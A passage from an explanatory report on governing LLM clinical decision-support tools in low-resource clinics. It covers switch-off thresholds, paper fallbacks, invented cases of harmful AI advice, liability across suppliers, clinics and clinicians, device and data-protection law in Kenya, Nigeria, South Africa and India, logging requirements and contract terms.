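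| The reviewer finds seriously harmful advice in four or more of the month's 50 visits | Hides all the LLM's advice but keeps logging it |
| The newest data behind a risk score are more than six weeks old | Hides the scores and uses a list of late patients |
| The supplier changes the model | Hides the advice until somebody has rerun the old notes |
| Nobody does the monthly review for two months in a row | Turns the tool off until somebody can |

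The limit of four is a compromise between switching the tool off needlessly and missing a rise in harmful answers. If 2.5% of answers are seriously harmful, as in the safety study, a clinic would reach the limit by chance about once in 28 months. If the rate rose to 10%, the clinic would reach it in three months out of four. Switching the tool off also deprives clinicians of its correct warnings, so when only one kind of alert is faulty, the clinic should turn off only that kind.

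Staff need to know when the tool is off and have something to use instead. Obong’o and colleagues recommend planning for technical disruptions before introducing such a tool.

A basic fallback kit contains blank visit forms with the same fields as the EMR, printed treatment guidelines, a card of danger signs and a senior clinician's phone number. For HIV care, the clinic can also print a dated list of upcoming and missed appointments every week and keep it locked away. Staff should practise with the kit for half a day every few months, while the connection works. After a real outage, they should enter the paper records with the date of each visit before turning the risk flags back on. Otherwise, everyone who collected drugs during the outage will appear to have missed their appointment.

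## Who is accountable when an alert causes harm?

A clinic can switch off a faulty tool within minutes, but the tool may already have harmed a patient. Somebody then has to find the cause, compensate the patient and fix the fault. At least six parties can influence a single alert, and each can plausibly blame another.

### An unsuitable drug

In an invented case, a 34-year-old man comes to a private clinic in Nairobi with a fever and a cough. He is allergic to penicillin, and a nurse entered the allergy in the EMR two years ago. The clinical officer diagnoses pneumonia and chooses an antibiotic. An LLM reviews her notes and recommends amoxicillin instead, a common first choice for pneumonia but also a type of penicillin. The waiting room is full, and she accepts the suggestion without asking about allergies. That evening the man's throat swells and his blood pressure collapses. He survives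 after two days in intensive care, but he owes the hospital more than he earns in a year.

The cause is an EMR update from three weeks earlier, after which the software stopped sending the allergy list to the LLM.

| Party | What it controlled | Its part in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The model and its updates | Its model recommended a penicillin without asking about allergies |
| EMR company | Which data reach the model, how alerts look, the logs | Released the update without checking what the LLM received |
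| Clinic | Choice of tool, prompt, alert threshold, training, workload | Wrote a prompt that didn't mention allergies, and never reran old notes after the update |
| Ministry and its agencies | National guidelines, certification, inspection | Certified the EMR without testing its clinical advice |
| Donor | What the grant pays for | Paid for installation but not for anyone to check updates |
| Clinician | Questions, examination, prescription | Didn't ask about allergies |

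Control is similarly divided at Penda, which chose the model and wrote the prompt, while its EMR company helped build the tool. Korom and colleagues write that the design works with any general LLM, so Penda can also change suppliers. Yet clinicians in the randomised trial remained responsible for every diagnosis, prescription and referral, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Like the officer in the invented case, a clinician can be responsible for a prescription but unable to see which fields the EMR sent to the model.

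To win a negligence claim, the man has to show that somebody owed him a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and harmed him as a result. The claim is easiest to make against the officer, because a careful clinician asks about allergies with or without an LLM. Her employer, the clinic, would usually have to pay, since Kenya's common law makes employers liable for their staff's negligence at work. The clinic could then try to recover some of the money from the EMR company, which made the original mistake. The man would struggle to sue the company himself, because he would have to prove what its software sent to the LLM on one particular morning.

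### A missed alert and an ignored one

In a second invented case, an officer sees a coughing baby, types "64 breaths per minute" and diagnoses a cold. That rate is a warning sign of pneumonia, but the LLM returns a green tick. The baby is in hospital two days later. The clinic had recently rewritten the prompt to reduce pop-ups, and the new version was too lenient about breathing rates.

The officer made the first mistake, and might have made it without the tool, though the tool's tick may have ended any doubt she had. The supplier and the EMR company did nothing wrong unless one of them changed something without telling the clinic. The clinic's responsibility depends on how it changed the prompt. Any threshold lets some errors through, so a missed case doesn't by itself prove negligence. The change was defensible if the clinic tested the new prompt on old cases, saw what it would miss and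 recorded why it accepted those misses, but not if a manager just edited the prompt one evening because staff were complaining. The ministry and the donor share responsibility mainly if nobody required or paid for such a test.

Now suppose the LLM does show a red alert recommending oxygen and transfer to a hospital, and the officer closes it and sends the baby home. Before blaming her alone, an investigator should find out whether the alert appeared on her screen, how many wrong alerts she had already closed that day, and whether the clinic had oxygen. The clinic controls staffing and the number of alerts, and the ministry or a donor may control whether there is an ambulance. If the alert was visible, correct and possible to follow, and she had no reason to reject it, she is responsible as she would be for any other clinical mistake.

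Treating every ignored alert as misconduct would be unworkable, because most of the staff would face a disciplinary hearing if they were judged by the standard of the expert panel in Penda's trial.

### The law in four countries

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is decision support a medical device? | It can be; the law includes software | Yes, if it has a medical purpose | Yes, if it has a medical purpose | Yes, if it has a medical purpose; plain record-keeping isn't |
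| Who approves it? | Digital Health Agency certifies digital tools; Pharmacy and Poisons Board regulates devices | The regulator NAFDAC registers each product | The regulator SAHPRA licenses companies, but doesn't yet register products | Central or state licensing authority |
| Can patients refuse fully automated decisions? | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | No such right |
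| Must anyone report clinical incidents? | Yes, but with gaps | The software guidelines don't mention it | Yes | Yes, within 15 days if serious and unexpected |

All four countries define a medical device by purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. An LLM that recommends antibiotics clearly has such a purpose. A score that predicts missed HIV visits is harder to classify, because a missed visit is not a disease, although it can lead to one. These scores, the most widely used of the tools, could therefore fall outside device law.

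Kenya's *Digital Health Act* (Kenya Law, 2023) set up the Digital Health Agency to certify digital health tools. Under the binding *Digital Health (Health Information Management Procedures) Regulations, 2025* (Kenya Gazette, 2025), a clinic may not use an uncertified tool, and a certificate lasts two years. Suppliers already operating in April 2025 had six months to apply and can continue unless the agency rejects them. The certification criteria cover functions, data quality, security and data exchange, but none expressly covers the accuracy of clinical advice. A clinic must report a data breach within 48 hours, but the regulations contain no similar duty to report harm to a patient from bad advice.

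That duty comes from device law. Under Kenya Law's *Pharmacy and Poisons Act*, software can be a medical device. Kenya Law's *The Pharmacy and Poisons (Pharmacovigilance and Post Market Surveillance) Rules* (2022) require whoever places a device on the market, including by donation, to notify the Pharmacy and Poisons Board of serious incidents, so a donor-funded supplier can't assume it is exempt. Health workers must also report adverse events, but the rules define these as events during treatment with a medicine. The baby's untreated pneumonia doesn't fit that definition. The man's reaction to amoxicillin does, but a report about the drug could easily leave out the LLM.

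A new guideline on medical software may fill some of these gaps, but its status is unclear. *New rules set for health apps medical software* (The Star, 2026) reported in April that the board had published it. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) called it a draft that same month, and *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in May that the board was still drafting it. The guideline covers AI that helps clinicians make decisions, and would require evidence before launch and annual reports afterwards. A board official told The Star that developers must show that data will stay in Kenya and won't go to third parties. Taken literally, this would stop clinics from sending notes to a foreign LLM.

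Enforcement is a weakness. The board was still hiring technical staff in April. Ireri and Omondi (2026), in *Regulatory Updates*, describe a nine-member expert committee and a policy of relying on foreign approvals, but those approvals don't cover a prompt that a Nairobi clinic wrote itself. The health ministry runs the programme that supplies the HIV risk score tool, and the ministry's principal secretary sits on the Digital Health Agency's board, so an investigation by the agency wouldn't be fully independent.

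The courts could still strike down Kenya's Digital Health Act. The High Court declared it unconstitutional in 2024 because of inadequate public participation (judgment published by Kenya Law), but the Court of Appeal suspended that ruling until it decides the case, according to Clyde & Co's *Health data protection in Kenya* (2026).

A Kenyan court has nevertheless enforced the rules when regulators didn't. In June 2026 the High Court suspended Rology, an AI-powered radiology platform, until it complies with digital health and data protection law, after a petition on behalf of officials of a professional radiology association (Gitonga, 2026, *Court blocks Rology operations over health data compliance failures*, The Standard). The court also found that the medical council had failed to supervise the company properly (TechTrends KE, 2026, *Rology's Suspension Brings Kenya's Health-Tech Oversight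 Into Focus*). The orders concerned registration and patient records, so the case doesn't settle who pays for a wrong diagnosis.

Data protection law adds little in the three invented cases. Section 35 of Kenya's *The Data Protection Act* (2019) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. A clinician who reads an LLM's advice and then prescribes makes the decision herself. The right could matter if software shortened a flagged patient's drug supply without anyone reviewing it. The *AI Guidance Note* (2026), which Kenya's data protection regulator (ODPC) published in July, covers automated decisions and impact assessments, but guidance can't create new legal duties.

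**Nigeria.** NAFDAC's *Guidelines for Registration of Software as a Medical Device (SaMD) in Nigeria* (2024) repeat the rule, based on the regulator's founding Act, that nobody may sell or use an unregistered medical device. The guidelines sort software into four categories by the seriousness of the condition and the influence of the output. A tool that guides treatment falls into category II for a serious condition and category III for a critical one. The manufacturer has to reconsider the category if the product's stated purpose changes, but the guidelines have no rule for a new model version with the same purpose. An LLM tool could therefore change many times under one certificate, which lasts five years. The Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people a right similar to Kenya's over fully automated decisions.

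South Africa's Medicines and Related Substances Act includes software in its definition of a device. *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices*, guidance from the regulator SAHPRA dated September 2025, lists both clinical decision support and algorithms that predict a patient's deterioration as examples. Importers and manufacturers need an establishment licence and must list their devices. The main weakness is that SAHPRA hasn't begun registering individual products, so a company can hold a licence before anyone has examined its tool in the detail that registration would require.

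For higher-risk tools, SAHPRA also asks for evidence of approval in one of six foreign jurisdictions or by the WHO, which a tool built for South African clinics may not have. Incident reports must include cases where the software could have caused harm but didn't, which would cover a wrong drug that a pharmacist noticed in time. South Africa's data protection act restricts decisions based solely on automated profiling, including profiling of a person's health.

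India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017 are binding, and CDSCO's *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) explains how the regulator applies them. An EMR that only stores records and schedules visits isn't a device, but it may become one if it gains functions that support clinical decisions. A new version needs approval if it affects safety or effectiveness, while smaller changes need only a notification. Manufacturers should also monitor for hallucinations, which the guidance defines as false information that a model produces with high confidence.

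The Indian guidance comes closest to dealing with a general-purpose LLM inside a medical tool. If a medical product contains off-the-shelf software, the product's manufacturer has to explain how the software affects safety. This would put the main duty on whoever built the tool, not on the LLM's supplier. However, a product's classification depends heavily on the manufacturer's own statement of its purpose, so a company has a reason to describe a tool that gives advice as one that only keeps records.

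India's data protection act of 2023 gives people no right against automated decisions. It does require data used to make decisions about them to be complete and accurate, and the man's record was incomplete because his allergy list was missing. However, that duty takes effect only in May 2027, under the timetable the government published in November 2025.

### What the World Health Organization advises

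The WHO's guidance deals with liability more directly than most of these laws, but it does not bind governments. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (June 2021) makes responsibility and accountability one of its six principles. It recommends human supervision at defined points and a way for people harmed by a tool to challenge the decision and get redress. It also warns that when many parties contribute to a tool, each may leave responsibility to the others. One answer it suggests is to hold everyone who developed and deployed the tool collectively responsible, whatever their intentions.

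Further guidance in January 2024 covered large multimodal models, which are general-purpose systems such as GPT-4o that handle text, images and other data. It recommends that liability cover the whole chain from developer to clinic, so that patients can get compensation even when they can't easily prove who was at fault. The options it discusses include presuming that the tool caused the harm and setting up funds that pay patients without proof of fault.

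The newer African guidance gives more practical detail on safety than on compensation. For example, SAHPRA's communication explains how a manufacturer should monitor a tool and report incidents, including by tracking the suggestions that clinicians rejected, but not who should pay a harmed patient's hospital bill.

### Should the clinician carry the responsibility?

The best argument for leaving responsibility with the clinician is that only she has met the patient. She can ask about allergies, notice that a baby is struggling to breathe and reject advice that doesn't fit. If she knows she will answer for the prescription, she has a reason to do these things. Patients and courts also know whom to hold responsible, and no country has to pass a new law.

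Making suppliers pay for every bad suggestion could also make the tools worse. A company afraid of lawsuits would add warnings, and clinicians would stop reading them. The company might also withdraw from countries where it earns little.

The argument against making clinicians responsible for catching errors is that this only helps if they can catch them. Clinicians often accept wrong advice, even after training, and the officer could not have known that an update had removed the allergy list, however careful she was. She can also be blamed both for following bad advice and for ignoring good advice, while the people who chose the model, the prompt and the length of her visits face no consequences. Those people then have less reason to fix the fault, and the next officer makes the same mistake.

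Sharing liability according to control would give each party a reason to fix what it can. South Africa has part of such a system in its Consumer Protection Act of 2008, which counts software as goods and makes producers, importers, distributors and retailers liable for harm from defective goods without proof of negligence. It is unclear whether a court would treat one bad recommendation from an LLM as a defect. Shared liability also tends to produce long disputes between companies, and patients still have to pay their bills in the meantime.

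A no-fault fund avoids that wait. The patient has to show that the tool contributed to the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Staff may also report mistakes more openly if a report doesn't expose them to a lawsuit. Such schemes are possible in poorer countries. During the covid pandemic, COVAX offered no-fault compensation for serious vaccine injuries in 92 low- and middle-income economies.

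The fund's cost is hard to predict. If one visit in 10,000 led to a valid claim and the average payment were $1,000, the fund would need 10 US cents per visit, compared with about 4 cents for running the LLM in Penda's trial. If one visit in 1,560 led to a valid claim, the highest rate of harm consistent with the trial's data, the fund would need 64 cents per visit. Paying doctors and lawyers to assess claims would add to the cost.

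A fund for AI errors would also be unfair, because it would compensate the man in the invented case but not a man harmed by the same drug when his clinician prescribed it without any software. Covering both would be fairer but far more expensive. The fund would also give careless suppliers little reason to improve if it never recovered money from them.

For most clinics, it is sensible for the clinic, or the county that runs it, to compensate the patient first and then recover money from whichever supplier caused the fault. The clinician would face discipline only if her decision was unreasonable given what was on her screen and the time she had. Existing law already allows this arrangement, but it requires good records. It doesn't help if the clinic has no insurance and no money, which is where a pooled fund would be most useful.

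### The record an investigator needs

An investigator has to be able to reconstruct what happened between the clinician's typing and the final prescription. For the man with the allergy, the record might contain the following:

| Record | What it shows in this case |
|---|---|
| The exact data the model received | The allergy list was missing |
| Model version and EMR release | The list disappeared with the latest EMR release; the model hadn't changed |
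| Prompt version and alert threshold | The prompt didn't mention allergies |
| The model's full output | It recommended amoxicillin |
| When the alert appeared on the screen | 10:42, before the man went to the pharmacy |
| The clinician's response and any reason | She accepted the advice after six seconds |
| The final decision | Amoxicillin replaced her first choice |

With this record, the investigator can resend the same note to the same model, with and without the allergy list, to test whether the missing list caused the bad advice. Each version needs several runs because an LLM's answers vary. If the model warns about penicillin in 19 of 20 runs with the list and in none without it, the missing list was almost certainly the cause. If it warns in only five of 20 runs with the list, the model was unreliable even when it had the information, and the clinic that chose it shares the blame.

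A clinic's logs can meet Kenya's legal standard and still lack the evidence needed to decide who is accountable for harm from an alert. The Kenya Gazette regulations require clinics to keep tamper-proof logs of users' actions, with times and user names, for at least 20 years. Such a log would show that an officer clicked on something and when, but it needn't include the model's input, its version or the text of the alert. Penda's audit of the first version of its AI tool kept more of this evidence. For each case, it kept the notes before the advice, the advice itself and the final notes. These records show what changed, but not whether an alert was visible.

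Twenty years of records from Penda's tool would fit on one ordinary hard drive. The tool makes about 8,000 model calls a day, so the records would take up about 580 gigabytes over that time if each one is 10 kilobytes and the clinic stores each version of the prompt only once. Privacy is a bigger concern than storage, because the log duplicates patients' notes. Only a few named people should have access to the log, and they should record each time they open it.

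The EMR company shouldn't hold the only copy, since the company may itself be under investigation. A clinic can send a copy each night to storage that the company can't alter. Tampering with health data is an offence under Kenya's Digital Health Act, and a second copy makes tampering much easier to prove.

### What to put in the contract

A clinic can't rely on a supplier's goodwill after a patient has been hurt, so it needs these rights in writing beforehand. In Kenya a contract must exist anyway if the supplier handles patient data on the clinic's behalf, because ODPC's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations, 2021* (2021) include a rule on contracts between the two. The clinic can add the following terms, in which the periods are only suggestions:

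| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Logs | The supplier hands over the full record of a visit within two working days, and deletes nothing while an investigation is open |
| Updates | The clinic gets 30 days' notice of any change to the model, the prompt or the data sent to the model, and can refuse or reverse it |
| Old versions | The previous model stays available for testing for at least a year |
| Incidents | Each party tells the others about a suspected harm within two days, including harm at other clinics |
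| Liability | The supplier pays for harm from faults it controlled, up to a sum that would cover a serious injury |
| Exit | The clinic can switch off the AI and keep the EMR, and can take all records and logs with it in a format other software can read |

Being told about updates also helps a clinic obey the law. Kenyan regulations require the clinic or its supplier to tell the Digital Health Agency about system changes that affect functionality or security, and the agency then audits the tool again. A clinic that learns of a change from a strange alert can't report it in time. Investigators also need access to old versions, because suppliers retire their models and a test can't be repeated on a model that no longer exists.

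The liability term will be the hardest to get. Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to roughly a year's fees. For Penda's LLM, that would be about $16,000, which might not cover one patient's intensive care and lost income. A single clinic has little chance of changing a global AI company's standard terms, so it should focus on negotiating with its EMR company, which is smaller and wants the clinic's business. A ministry or donor buying for hundreds of clinics can ask the AI company for more. Donors can also make these terms a condition of their grants and pay for the clinic to export its records when the grant ends.
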